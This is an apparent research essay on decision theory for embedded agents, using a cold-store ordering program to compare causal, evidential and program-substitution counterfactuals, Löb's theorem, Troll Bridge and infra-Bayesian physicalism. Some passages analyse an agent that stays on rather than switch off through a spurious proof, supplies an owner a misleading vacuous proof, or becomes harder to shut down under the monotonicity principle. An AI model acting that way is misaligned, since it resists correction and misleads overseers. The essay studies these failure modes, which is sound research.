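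*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) discusses a proposal by Vladimir Slepnev that also has this problem. The agent tries to prove what every action is worth and then picks the best. To compare actions, it needs conditionals about actions it won't take, and these can be vacuously true. An agent that only has to prove that some action achieves a fixed goal avoids the problem, because it takes that action and so makes the "if" part true. But an agent with a default action, which it abandons only if it can prove that another is better, has the same weakness as Slepnev's.

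In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev describes an agent based on updateless decision theory (UDT) that accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious prover can therefore steer the agent with a valid proof.

Demski and Garrabrant write about banknotes and don't apply their proof to an agent's absence. The cold-store versions that follow extend their argument and are not published results.

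### If the agent takes its own running as an axiom

Suppose the agent's theory includes X, the statement that the start signal arrived, and let N be the number of unspoiled crates. For every number n, the theory proves "not-X → N = n" in one line, because not-X contradicts X. An agent that reports the first value it proves might say that the store would hold zero or a million unspoiled crates without the agent.

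These proofs are worthless, but they aren't self-fulfilling and don't need Löb's theorem. The signal arrived this morning regardless of what the agent proves this afternoon. Anyone who notices the problem can fix it by removing X from the agent's premises. That doesn't work for the banknotes, because "I take the five" was never a premise, and the agent made it true by acting on the proof.

An agent can also get into this position without having X as an axiom, for example by deriving X from its startup log.

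### If the agent's theory leaves its running open

Now suppose the agent reasons only from what someone could have known before the signal was sent. Its theory includes the equations for the store but doesn't settle whether the signal arrived or whether the grid is good. The agent can prove that if the signal failed and the grid was good, 40 crates would be left. It can't also prove that a million would be left, because its theory allows the signal to fail while the grid is good, and the store couldn't then hold both 40 crates and a million.

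The failed signal alone doesn't let the agent prove how many crates would be left, since a bad grid would leave none and a good one would leave 40. It would need probabilities to get any further. If the signal could fail only when the grid was bad, the theory would prove that a failed signal means an empty store, which is the evidential answer rather than the causal one. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* notes that proof-based agents generally resemble evidential ones in this respect, because both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know.

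With that wiring, the agent must also be careful about what else it adds to its premises. If it notices that the lights are on across town, it can infer that the grid is good and therefore that the signal arrived. It can then prove again that without the signal there would be a million crates.

A self-fulfilling proof is possible here only if something acts on proofs in the world where the agent is never activated. Suppose a backup machine starts when the signal fails, and throws out all the stock if it can prove "not-X → N = 0". If that sentence is provable, the backup machine finds the proof on any day the signal fails and empties the store. The sentence is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. It is also correct as a counterfactual, since the backup machine really would throw out the stock. A self-fulfilling proof is spurious only if it makes the sentence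 true by making its "if" part false.

### If switching off is one of the agent's options

Suppose the program can switch itself off at dawn, before it orders anything, and a clerk orders 100 crates on any day the program is off. The grid is good, and the forecaster's 40 crates are already on the shelves. The store will have 100 crates if the program stays on and 140 if it switches off. The owner wants as many crates as possible.

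The program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "(stay on → N = x) and (switch off → N = y)". It stays on if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it switches off. This is the five-and-ten agent with "stay on" replacing the five and "switch off" replacing the ten.

Let P be "(stay on → N = 100) and (switch off → N = 0)". If P is provable, the program finds a proof that staying on is better, and stays on. The store then holds 100 crates, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is true because its condition, that the program switches off, is false. So if P is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The program therefore stays on, and the owner loses out on the 40 crates that the clerk would have added.

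This result does not depend on self-preservation. If the program stayed on by default and needed a proof before switching off, the same argument would make it switch off, even if no clerk came and the store was left with 40 crates.

A spurious counterfactual can also arise when the owner controls the switch. Suppose the owner asks the program every morning to prove that the store would be empty without it, and leaves it on only if it succeeds. If "off → N = 0" is provable, the program gives the owner the proof and stays on, so "off" is false and the sentence is vacuously true. A program that can reason about the owner's rule will therefore find the proof, even though the store would do better with the clerk. Each step is valid, but the owner wrongly reads a logical "if" as a statement about what would happen with the program off.

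In both examples, the program is running while it reasons about its later absence. The trap depends on this order, because a program can act on a proof about being switched off this afternoon but not on one about having failed to start this morning.

### Does a little uncertainty help?

Real agents are never certain what they will do, because even an agent that knows its own code can't be sure its hardware will run that code correctly. This uncertainty gives every option a positive probability, so the agent can condition on options it expects to reject.

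Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this often doesn't help. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%. Second, a conditional probability can exist and still be unreasonable. For example, suppose an agent almost always takes the path on the left. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but the agent would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If that is its only reason for going left, its reasoning is faulty, because a healthy agent might do well on the right.

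The cold store has the same problem. Suppose the program always chooses to stay on and is off only when the start signal fails. Five out of six such failures come with a blackout. If the clerk orders 100 crates on those days too, the average stock is 140/6, or about 23 crates. Staying on gives about 100, so the program stays on. If it deliberately switched off on an ordinary day, the expected stock would be about 139.9 crates. But it never does, so its only evidence about being off comes from days when the start signal failed.

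The earlier estimate of 6.7 crates for a failed start signal is low for the same reason. But that estimate isn't self-perpetuating, because reporting it doesn't change the chance that the signal fails.

### Trying things at random

An agent can get better evidence about its options through epsilon-exploration, which means taking each action with at least some small probability, ε, and learning from the results. Without exploration, a wrong estimate can last forever. For example, a bet on what will happen if the machine is off is void on every day that the machine runs, so nobody loses money by betting badly.

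Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant warn that otherwise the agent could treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule that makes the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure which action it will take.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from unpredictable exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The agent might benefit from stealing as a rare random act, because the interviewer can't predict it and may not think a one-off anomaly deserves punishment. But an agent that steals as a policy won't get the job.

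Trying every option is also dangerous. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) points out that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. Demski would rather have agents experiment when they think the information is worth the risk.

#### Random non-activation

The counterpart for absence would be to randomly not start the program. Each morning, a device not connected to the grid could withhold the start signal with probability 0.01, much as the noisy gas would. Over 10,000 days, the program would be absent on about 100. If we leave out the clerk, the average stock on those days should be close to the causal figure of 39.96 crates.

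The program would have to learn about these days from the store's records the next time it runs. A successor or the owner could also read them. This would work for an absence of one day, but if the program never starts, somebody else has to collect and use the evidence.

A running program also always knows that the device let it start, so it can't be kept unsure whether today is an off day, as an exploring agent can be kept unsure whether it is about to explore. It might therefore treat off days as a different kind of day and ignore what happened on them. To prevent this, its designers would have to build in the assumption that on and off days are otherwise alike, which a truly random device would justify.

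The method has a limit similar to the one in the security-guard example. On days when the program isn't started, everyone at the store knows that it is still installed and will probably be back tomorrow, and the forecaster still simulates it and stocks 40 crates. Random non-activation therefore measures the effect of the start signal, not what would happen if the owner had never bought the program. To learn that, she could install the program in a randomly chosen half of a large group of stores and compare the two halves.

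### The chicken rule

The usual way to block spurious proofs is the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take.

Suppose the program in the store proves that switching off would leave no crates. By calculating what the clerk would do, it can also prove that switching off would leave 140. Both can be true only if the program doesn't switch off, so it has in effect proved that it will stay on. The chicken rule then makes it switch off, and the store holds 140 crates. The claim that switching off would leave no crates is now false, so a proof of it no longer guarantees its truth, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If the program's theory is sound, it never finds such a proof and never has to use the rule.

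Benson-Tilsen (2014) objects that the rule undermines the agent's knowledge of itself and is hard to extend to probabilities. An agent that could rewrite its own code might also choose to remove the rule. The rule also doesn't help with past events, because a program that proves its start signal arrived can't then prevent its arrival.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* describes a problem that defeats the chicken rule, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 and not crossing is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, the troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10.

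In the purely logical version, a dumb reason means that Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is inconsistent. The agent uses PA to prove what each action is worth, and takes the action with the highest value it can prove. This avoids the trouble with the banknotes, because it can prove that the ten is worth 10. At the bridge, it reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I cross, and suppose PA proves that crossing is worth −10.
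2. I cross only if PA also proves that crossing is worth 10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different values for the same action, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing is worth −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing is worth −10, crossing is worth −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing is worth −10.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge. Demski is bothered by the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed. He doesn't object to the choice itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

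The choice itself looks wrong once the agent uses probabilities. The agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, which is a form of the chicken rule, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected value. The troll punishes it only for crossing because of the chicken rule. Much the same proof makes the agent certain that crossing would trigger the troll, so it refuses to cross even if the explosion would be only 0.000001 worse than not crossing and crossing safely would still be worth 10.

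Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. An agent that learns from both experience and proofs might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 per crossing, then discover the proof and never cross again. A simple learner that doesn't reason about proofs can keep crossing if it starts optimistic enough.

A commenter thought the agent's reasoning could sound quite sane: if I crossed, I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so I had better not cross. Demski replied with a chess example. A player considering an unusual move shouldn't assume that making it would show they had gone mad and would play the rest of the game badly. They can't know that the move is mad until they work out its consequences assuming they are sane.

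The same argument can keep a program from switching off. Suppose the engineers throw out all the stock if the program switches off because of the chicken rule, which they regard as a malfunction. If it switches off for any other reason, the clerk comes in and the store holds 140 crates. If the program proved that switching off would leave the store empty, it would switch off only because of the chicken rule, and the engineers would throw out the stock. The claim is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. The program stays on with 100 crates, however unlikely the malfunction is.

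Agents that reason by proof seem to need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule makes this other kind of proof possible. Preferring short proofs doesn't solve the problem. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version without the troll, in which one action is worth 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other action is worth 5. This example was meant to counter the idea that proof length could distinguish real consequences from spurious ones.

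### Separating counterfactuals from proofs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers letting an agent's counterfactual estimates differ from what it can prove. The agent could then prove that crossing leads to an explosion and still estimate that crossing would be worth 10. The estimates would have to meet one basic condition, which is that if the agent believes doing B would lead to A, and it does B, then A must happen. The agent can therefore test an estimate by acting on it.

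Demski thinks this gives the agent too much freedom. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual estimates differ from its ordinary conditional ones, someone could offer it a series of bets on which it is certain to lose money. But ordinary conditional estimates lead to the wrong answer at the bridge. He therefore wants the two kinds of estimate to agree in real situations but be able to differ inside a supposition.

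Suppose the agent has proved that crossing is bad. Its conditional estimate falls to −10, but its counterfactual estimate stays at 10, so it crosses. Because it has a good reason to cross, the bridge holds. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore not make crossing bad, so Löb's theorem no longer applies, the agent never finds the proof, and both estimates remain at 10. Demski says he hasn't yet constructed a theory that does this.

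His condition gives less protection against mistakes about absence. A program can switch itself off to test its estimate of what happens when it does, but it has to rely on someone else's records for the result. It can't test its estimate of what would have happened if its start signal had failed this morning.

### Asking about a different program

Another repair replaces the agent with a different program before asking what would happen. It treats the store as a function, N(p), where p is whichever program runs there. The agent can then calculate N(always stay on) = 100 and N(always switch off) = 140. Each program really does behave as described, so neither statement has a false "if" part that would make it vacuously true. The agent compares the two numbers and switches off.

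Replacing the program with substitutes whose choices are fixed is close to causal intervention, with the program's choice as the variable the agent sets. It therefore requires a boundary between the program and the rest of the world, which an embedded agent doesn't start with. The method can also go wrong when others inspect the program. Suppose another player will cooperate only if that causes the agent to cooperate. The other player can't affect a substitute's fixed choice, so it never cooperates with one. An agent that uses substitutes to judge its options will conclude that cooperation is pointless.

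In the store, the answer again depends on which program the forecaster simulated. Suppose she simulated the decision to switch off as well as the orders. If the agent puts the substitute only in its own machine, switching off gives 140 crates. If it also puts the substitute in her simulation, the store holds only the clerk's 100, the same as if the program had stayed on.

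## Can an agent represent that its program is run nowhere?

A Cartesian agent such as AIXI can represent only that its percepts stop. To represent that nothing anywhere runs its program, an agent needs hypotheses about which computations the physical world carries out. Infra-Bayesian physicalism provides such hypotheses, but the original version's hypotheses can never rule out that the program is running. A later version removes this restriction but loses a useful mathematical property as a result.

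### Death as missing probability

AIXI predicts its next percept from a weighted mixture of environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Because some programs never halt, the probabilities in this mixture can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If the history so far is h and the agent takes action a, its probability of death in environment ν is

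L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over every percept that might come next. The agent's policy needs a new percept before it can produce another action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

Martin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a more familiar picture of death, in which the missing probability goes to an extra percept that carries zero reward and repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in both. As a result, adding a constant to all rewards, which normally makes no difference to an agent, can change whether it seeks or avoids death. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its other prospects have positive value, but takes any action that is certain to kill it if all its rewards are negative.

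This model represents percepts stopping, but it doesn't describe the world afterwards. Suppose the program in the cold store expects a stock count every morning and assigns a probability of 0.0006 to receiving nothing. Its model doesn't describe the crates on mornings when no count arrives. The model also can't distinguish a broken machine from a world that contains no copy of the program, because the agent receives no percepts in either case.

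### Probability missing before the first percept

The mathematics used to represent an agent's death could also represent an agent that never starts. In this framework, ν(x) is the probability that the sequence of percepts begins with x. The definition requires only that ν(ε) is at most 1, even though every sequence begins with the empty sequence, ε. One could therefore interpret 1 − ν(ε) as the probability that there is no sequence at all because the agent never started.

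Martin and colleagues don't use the gap in this way. They define death as a missing percept after an action, so even an agent that dies at the first step has started and acted once.

For the cold store, the agent could have one hypothesis with a good grid, a weight of 0.999 and ν(ε) = 0.9999, and another with a bad grid, a weight of 0.001 and ν(ε) = 0.5. The total missing probability is 0.0006, which is the chance that the start signal fails. Now suppose a first percept arrives that is equally likely with either grid once the agent has started. As before, the fact that the agent started lowers the weight of the bad grid to about 0.0005. All later predictions are ratios:

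ν(next percept | history) = ν(history and next percept) / ν(history)

The factor ν(ε) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. An agent that began with a weight of 0.0005 on the bad grid and no missing probability would make the same predictions from then on. The possibility that the agent never started now amounts to a small adjustment to the weights of hypotheses about worlds where it did start.

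The estimated risk of dying falls more slowly. Each time the agent survives a risky step, a hypothesis that includes the risk loses weight relative to an otherwise identical one without it. If the machine has a 1% chance of breaking permanently each day, surviving 300 days divides the relative weight of the true hypothesis by about 20. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its own chance of dying tends to zero as it survives, even in a dangerous environment. Only the agent's death could correct this estimate, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

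AIXI can keep believing that jumping off a cliff would kill it, because it never jumps and so never gets misleading evidence that jumping is safe. It can't preserve the belief that it might never have started in the same way, because failing to start isn't one of its actions.

### Predicting the agent's own actions

An agent might do better if it also predicted its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as a single sequence that follows one set of rules. They prove that it can fail to learn a trivial environment where each percept repeats the previous action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct percept does not converge to 1. However, an adversary has to choose those actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself.

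Wyeth and Hutter repair this failure by rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. The agent can then learn deterministic environments whatever actions it takes, though Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this extends to stochastic ones. But the rescaling removes the shortfall from 1 that Martin and colleagues interpret as death. The repaired agent would therefore need an explicit death percept to represent even the end of its own experience.

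Meulemans and colleagues make the agent's own learning part of each universe it considers. Its predictions are guaranteed to converge if the true universe is among its hypotheses, which is difficult to ensure when several agents are modeling one another. They meet this condition with reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. They also show that a preference for simple universes favors those with similar agents, because two similar programs have a shorter combined description than two different ones. Such an agent could treat its own order in the cold store as evidence of what the forecaster's simulation showed.

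However, the agent predicts a sequence of its own actions and percepts. A universe in which nothing ran the agent would produce no such sequence, so the agent's first observation would rule out that universe.

Wyeth and Hutter also discuss a more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of a machine that computes the universe. This model can easily describe a tape with different bits in the agent's place. But Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. Another part of the tape could also still run the same program in a different form, and to determine whether it does, the agent needs a criterion for when a physical world runs a program.

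### When does a physical world run a program?

Kosoy and Appel propose such a criterion in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). They object that a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't ask what brought it into existence or favor a theory, such as evolution, for explaining that. Their hypotheses describe the universe from no particular point of view, and the agent looks for its own program in the universe described. That universe may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or several.

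In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with the podcast host Filan, Kosoy illustrates the advantage with the example of a towel thrown over a camera. A Cartesian agent describes everything in terms of its pixels, so "the laws of physics change when all my pixels go black" is a fairly simple hypothesis for it. In a description of the whole universe, the same hypothesis would need a complicated exception to physics for one particular camera.

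A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physics, meaning the possible states or histories of the world, and mathematics, which is represented by "computational universes" that each assign a result to every program. Only one assignment is correct for the programs that halt, but the agent doesn't know which. Programs that never halt get an arbitrary result, which doesn't matter because nothing in the physical world could reveal it.

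A small version of this is enough for the cold store. Consider only the ordering program, and suppose it must return either 0 or 60. There are two computational universes, one for each result. Let S be the set of results compatible with the physical world. If S contains only 60, the world depends on the result, so something has run the program. If S contains both 0 and 60, the world would be the same whether the result was 0 or 60, so nothing has run the program.

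| What happens in the store | Results compatible with the world | Does anything run the program? |
|---|---|---|
| The signal arrives and the machine orders 60 crates | 60 | Yes |
| The signal fails, but the forecaster has simulated the program and stocked 40 crates | 60 | Yes |
| The signal fails, and the forecaster has stocked 40 crates because of a note that reads "it always orders something" | 0 and 60 | No |

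The second row is the never-activated world of the original example, where the machine is off but the program still has an effect through the forecaster's simulation. In the third row, she stocks the same number of crates, but that number doesn't depend on today's result.

Kosoy told Filan that one should compare the probability distributions over physical states for each possible result of the program. If the two distributions don't overlap at all, the world is certainly running the program. In intermediate cases, where they overlap partly, the amount of overlap determines the probability that it is.

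Suppose there is no forecaster. If the program returns 60, the crates arrive whenever the start signal does. If it returns 0, no crates arrive. The two cases look the same only when the signal fails, which happens with probability 0.0006. Kosoy and Appel prove that in a case like this, the probability that nothing runs the program is at most

1 − d

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here d is 0.9994, so the limit is 0.0006.

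The same test connects a hypothesis to the agent's experience. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines lifting its left hand on seeing one, and then imagines lifting its right instead. If the universe would differ between the two cases, it is running the agent's program with a red room as input.

In Kosoy's theory, a program either runs on a given input or doesn't, perhaps with some probability, and this test doesn't count copies. She points out that two servers in separate rooms seem to be two copies, but it is much less clear how many copies there are when one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

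### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel call the operation that finds S the bridge transform. It starts with a joint belief about results and physical states, and adds the set of results compatible with each state. In the simplest cases, one can think of it as testing combinations of a result, a physical state and a set S. A combination passes if the result belongs to S and the original hypothesis allows every member of S together with that physical state.

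The candidate "the program returns 60, its machine delivers 60 crates, and S is {0, 60}" fails. Changing the return value from 60 to 0 gives a program that returns 0 while its working machine delivers 60 crates, which the hypothesis rules out. If the machine is off and nobody has simulated the program, the same change affects nothing in the store, so a candidate with S = {0, 60} passes.

#### Why the agent needs Knightian uncertainty

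An ordinary probability distribution doesn't work here. Suppose it gives the result 60 a probability of 0.7 and the result 0 a probability of 0.3, and the machine is off in both cases. If S were {0, 60}, one could replace every 60 with a 0. That would give 0 a probability of 1, but the hypothesis allows only 0.3. The candidate therefore fails even though nothing in the store depends on the program. With ordinary probabilities, the transform implies that nearly every program is running.

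The theory avoids this with Knightian uncertainty, which means it uses a set of probability distributions without giving them weights. The set can include one distribution that is certain of 0, another that is certain of 60, and all the mixtures between them. Replacing 60 with 0 then gives another distribution in the set, so the candidate passes. An agent that wants to know whether the world depends on a result therefore has to stay uncertain about the result.

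The agent also needs this uncertainty to choose what to do. To consider ordering nothing, it keeps only the distributions in which its program is certain to return 0. If the agent started with a single distribution that gave 60 any probability, it would discard that distribution and have none left. The agent finds each option's worst case among the distributions kept for that option, and prefers the option whose worst case is best. Like functional decision theory, this method changes the program's result everywhere the program is run, including in the forecaster's simulation.

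#### Where a policy applies

False memories are an exception. Suppose the forecaster gives her simulation an invented log, in which the program ordered nothing for a month, and asks what it would order next. Kosoy and Appel's definition applies a policy to a history only if the world ran the program at each earlier step and got the actions the history records. The log fails this condition, so the agent's policy doesn't determine what the simulation does next. The definition also requires the agent's own computer to be working correctly.

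Without these conditions, the agent would be responsible for the actions of copies with false memories. Kosoy and Appel argue that no guarantees about learning would then be possible, because an agent has to trust its memory to learn. They call the definition tentative. The one result they had in its favor was that the outcome doesn't depend on what a policy would do after a history that the policy itself rules out.

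If nothing runs the program, the choice of policy doesn't affect what happens. Kosoy told Filan that the agent can more or less ignore such worlds. That is reasonable for an agent choosing its actions, but an owner who asks what the store would contain without the program is asking about these worlds.

### The monotonicity principle

In the original theory, an agent can't say for certain that it is considering one of these worlds. In the store example, when the machine is off and nobody has simulated the program, the candidate with S = {0, 60} passes. The candidate in which the program returns 60 and S is {60} also passes, because S contains no other result to substitute for 60. The same argument works for every physical state, so the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't.

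Kosoy and Appel want more detail in a hypothesis to narrow down the possibilities and never to add new ones. Suppose the forecaster simulated the program, threw the printout in the bin and stocked the shelves from habit. A hypothesis that described only the crates would not show the simulation, but a more detailed one that also described the bin would. The less detailed hypothesis must therefore leave open that the program is running.

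The drawback is a restriction on what the agent can care about, called the monotonicity principle. In this theory, the agent tries to minimize its worst-case loss. Suppose the loss is 1 if anything runs the program and 0 if nothing does. In the store with the machine off, the transform allows both that the program runs and that it doesn't, so the worst-case loss is 1. In a store where the program is certainly running, the loss is also 1. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the store where the machine is off.

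If the loss is reversed, so that it is 1 when nothing runs the program and 0 otherwise, the store with the machine off still has a worst-case loss of 1, but the store with the running program has a loss of 0. The agent can therefore act on this preference. In general, it can act only on preferences for which running more computations never makes things worse.

For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then always the worst outcome, and making more copies of itself is never bad. Among several copies, only the best-off one counts. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get the agent to shut down. It also conflicts with human preferences, since people can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing.

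They offer four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

- People aren't perfect physicalists, so a theory of human preferences may need to describe Cartesian agents living in a physical universe.
- Something is wrong with the mathematics.
- No agent can be certain that death is final, since it has never died before. Someone who prefers death to a terrible life might be giving some probability to an afterlife.
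- The principle is correct, and people should accept its odd consequences.

The third response seems weak to me as an account of human preferences, because people who are sure there is no afterlife can still think some lives are worse than death. In a review of the work about a year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

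### A version that can rule the program out

A later version of the theory removes the monotonicity principle by changing the bridge transform. The new transform keeps only the candidates that leave as many results open as the hypothesis allows, then adds back whatever is needed for consistency. In the store where the machine is off and nobody has simulated the program, S can now only be {0, 60}, so the agent can represent that nothing runs its program.

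Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021. They warned that it would break the rule that a more detailed hypothesis never adds possibilities, and expected this to interfere with learning. The later version breaks a closely related rule. If an agent has no information about how a program's result relates to the physical world, it would be sensible to leave open whether they are connected, but the new transform implies that they are not. If the agent then learns that the result is 60, the transform implies that something is running the program, which it had previously ruled out.

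If a hypothesis leaves out the bin with the forecaster's printout, the new transform can wrongly imply that nothing ran the program, whereas the original would have been inconclusive. An agent using the new transform therefore needs a more complete description of the world before it can trust a result that its program is run nowhere.

In both versions, a hypothesis that settles what a program returns also implies that something runs the program. Kosoy and Appel worry that this makes it subjective whether a program is run, since the answer depends on what an agent knows. They suggest in reply that the agent is part of the physical universe, so once it has learned a result, the universe contains a record of that result.

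So the cold store's agent can't suppose that nothing runs its program while remembering that the program orders 60 crates. It has to set aside its knowledge of the order as well as its knowledge that it is running.

Even then, the agent doesn't get a definite number of crates. As with cutting the program's installation, the number could be 39.96 or 0, depending on what the forecaster would have done without a simulation. An agent with Knightian uncertainty can keep both possibilities and plan for the worse one, an empty store, but this doesn't give it evidence that the store would be empty.

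The theory's largest gap is that neither version has proven regret bounds for physicalist agents, which would limit how much an agent loses by having to learn which hypothesis is true. Nobody has shown that the new transform is the only one with the desired properties, or even the best. Some existing results, including part of the work that applies the theory to quantum mechanics, rely on monotonicity and would need new proofs.

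### Can a program tell that it is running?

So far, the agent has looked for its program in a description of the world. It might instead try a shortcut and argue, like Descartes, "I am reasoning, so something must be running me."

But this inference is itself one of the program's steps. An "l-zombie", short for "logical philosophical zombie", is a program that would reproduce a person's thoughts if anyone ran it, but that nobody ever runs. Its steps still include the conclusion that it exists, just as the digits of pi include ones that nobody has calculated. So the fact that a program's steps include this conclusion doesn't show that anyone runs the program.

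A program that does not infer from its own thinking that it is being run ends up with a stranger view. Unless the universe is large enough to contain every possible mind, only a tiny fraction of the programs that could think like a person are ever run. The program would therefore have to conclude that it is almost certainly an l-zombie, one of the many that are never run.

A good argument for accepting the inference anyway is that if every such program accepts it, every program that actually runs will be right. Only l-zombies will be wrong, and no one ever has an l-zombie's thoughts. One might even deny that l-zombies are wrong about anything, since a calculator that nobody switches on never gives a wrong answer. I think this is mostly a dispute about words, because the program has a definite output but never runs to produce it.

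The l-zombie's mistake seems to matter if someone acts on what the program would have done. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses. If it lands heads, she starts the program, tells it the result and asks it to give up one crate. If it lands tails, she leaves the machine off and stocks 20 crates only if she works out from the program's text that it would have agreed.

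A program that concludes "I am running, so the coin landed heads" will refuse, because it considers only the one crate it would lose by agreeing. But before the toss, a policy of agreeing is worth almost 20 crates on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An l-zombie's decision seems to have left the shelves empty on 999 tosses out of a thousand.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism describes this case differently. If the coin lands tails, the stock depends on how the program would answer the forecaster's message. The world would be different if the answer were different, so by Kosoy and Appel's criterion, the forecaster's own reasoning is running the program on that message, even though the machine is off. If she had only guessed the answer from the program's past orders, her stock wouldn't depend on the actual answer, and she wouldn't be running the program.

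The program is therefore right that something is running it, whichever way the coin lands. Its mistake is to infer from this that the machine in the store is on. It can't correct this mistake by checking its startup log, because the forecaster may have worked out what the program would do if it read a log showing that the machine had started.

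## When do the three methods agree, and which suits which purpose?

The three methods agree if three conditions hold. The failure of the start signal must share no causes with the rest of the world, nothing else may copy, simulate or predict the program, and the machine must affect the world only through its answer. The cold store breaks the first two conditions, so the three methods give very different answers for it.

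| Method | Crates with the agent | Crates without it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal intervention on the start signal | 99.9 | 39.96 | about 60 |
| Evidential conditioning on the start signal | 99.95 | 6.7 | about 93 |
| Supposing a different answer from the program | 99.89 | 0 | about 100 |

The store loses about 60 crates if someone disconnects the wire for a day. The owner should expect a gap of 93 crates between days when she hears that the machine started and days when she hears that it didn't. About 100 crates depend on the program's answer, wherever it runs.

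### What has to hold for the answers to match

Let g be the state of the grid, and let f(r) be the number of crates the forecaster stocks if the program's result is r. Let n(g, m, f) be the number of unspoiled crates, where the machine m is either off or idle, meaning that it runs but orders nothing. The three answers are then sums over the states of the grid:

- Intervention: Σ P(g) · n(g, off, f(60))
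- Conditioning: Σ P(g | not-X) · n(g, off, f(60))
- Supposing an empty order: Σ P(g) · n(g, idle, f(0))

Intervention and conditioning differ only in how they weight the grid, so they match if P(g | not-X) = P(g). Intervention and supposing an empty order match if f(0) = f(60) and an idle machine leaves the store in the same state as one that is off. The last sum omits the small chance that the signal fails anyway, but this makes no difference if idle and off have the same effect. Outside the crate example, g stands for everything that might share a cause with the signal, and f for everything that depends on the program's result other than through this machine.

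If an electrician rewires the signal so that the grid doesn't affect it, and the forecaster stocks 40 crates from habit, all three methods give 39.96 crates without the agent and an effect of about 60. The answers can also match by coincidence when the conditions don't hold.

The condition about the idle machine holds in the crate model, but real machines give off heat and attract attention. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing an AI in a box to hide whether it is running, rather than to restrain it. Any visible effect then comes from the AI's decisions and not from its mere existence.

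Shared causes are easy to overlook. If an unreliable supplier sold the store both the wire and the refrigeration unit, a dead signal would be a bad sign for the stock even with a perfect grid. Conditioning depends on whether the agent's beliefs connect the signal to the stock, so doubts about the supplier are enough to make the methods give different answers.

These conditions also answer a commenter's question on *Acausal trade barriers* about when an agent that values only what happens because it was switched on would behave differently from one that values only what it directly causes. The two agents have the same baseline when the activation event shares no causes with anything they care about. A faulty grid gives them different baselines, but a copy elsewhere doesn't, because both agents treat the copy's output as something that would have happened anyway.

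### Changing one feature at a time

Each row of the next table changes one thing about the original store, except for one row that combines two changes. The copy and the standby program have their own power supply, but a blackout still spoils everything in the store.

| Change to the store | Intervention | Conditioning | Supposing an empty order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.96 | 6.7 | 0 |
| The signal fails independently of the grid | 39.96 | 39.96 | 0 |
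| The forecaster stocks 40 crates from habit | 39.96 | 6.7 | 39.96 |
| Both of these changes | 39.96 | 39.96 | 39.96 |
| The forecaster mistakes an empty order for a real one a tenth of the time | 39.96 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| An exact copy on another machine also orders 60 crates | 99.9 | 16.7 | 0 |
| A different program on standby orders 60 crates if nobody has ordered by noon | 99.9 | 16.7 | 59.94 |

Rewiring the grid changes only the answer we get by conditioning, and changing the forecaster's method changes only the answer we get by supposing an empty order. A rough predictor matters less than a perfect one, but it can still matter a lot. In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, taking one box has the higher expected value if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

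The exact copy adds 60 crates to the world where this machine never starts, but none to the world where the program orders nothing, because the copy then orders nothing too. The agent's effect remains about 60 crates when measured by intervention, since the copy supplies its own 60 whether or not the agent starts. The effect rises to about 160 when measured by supposing an empty order.

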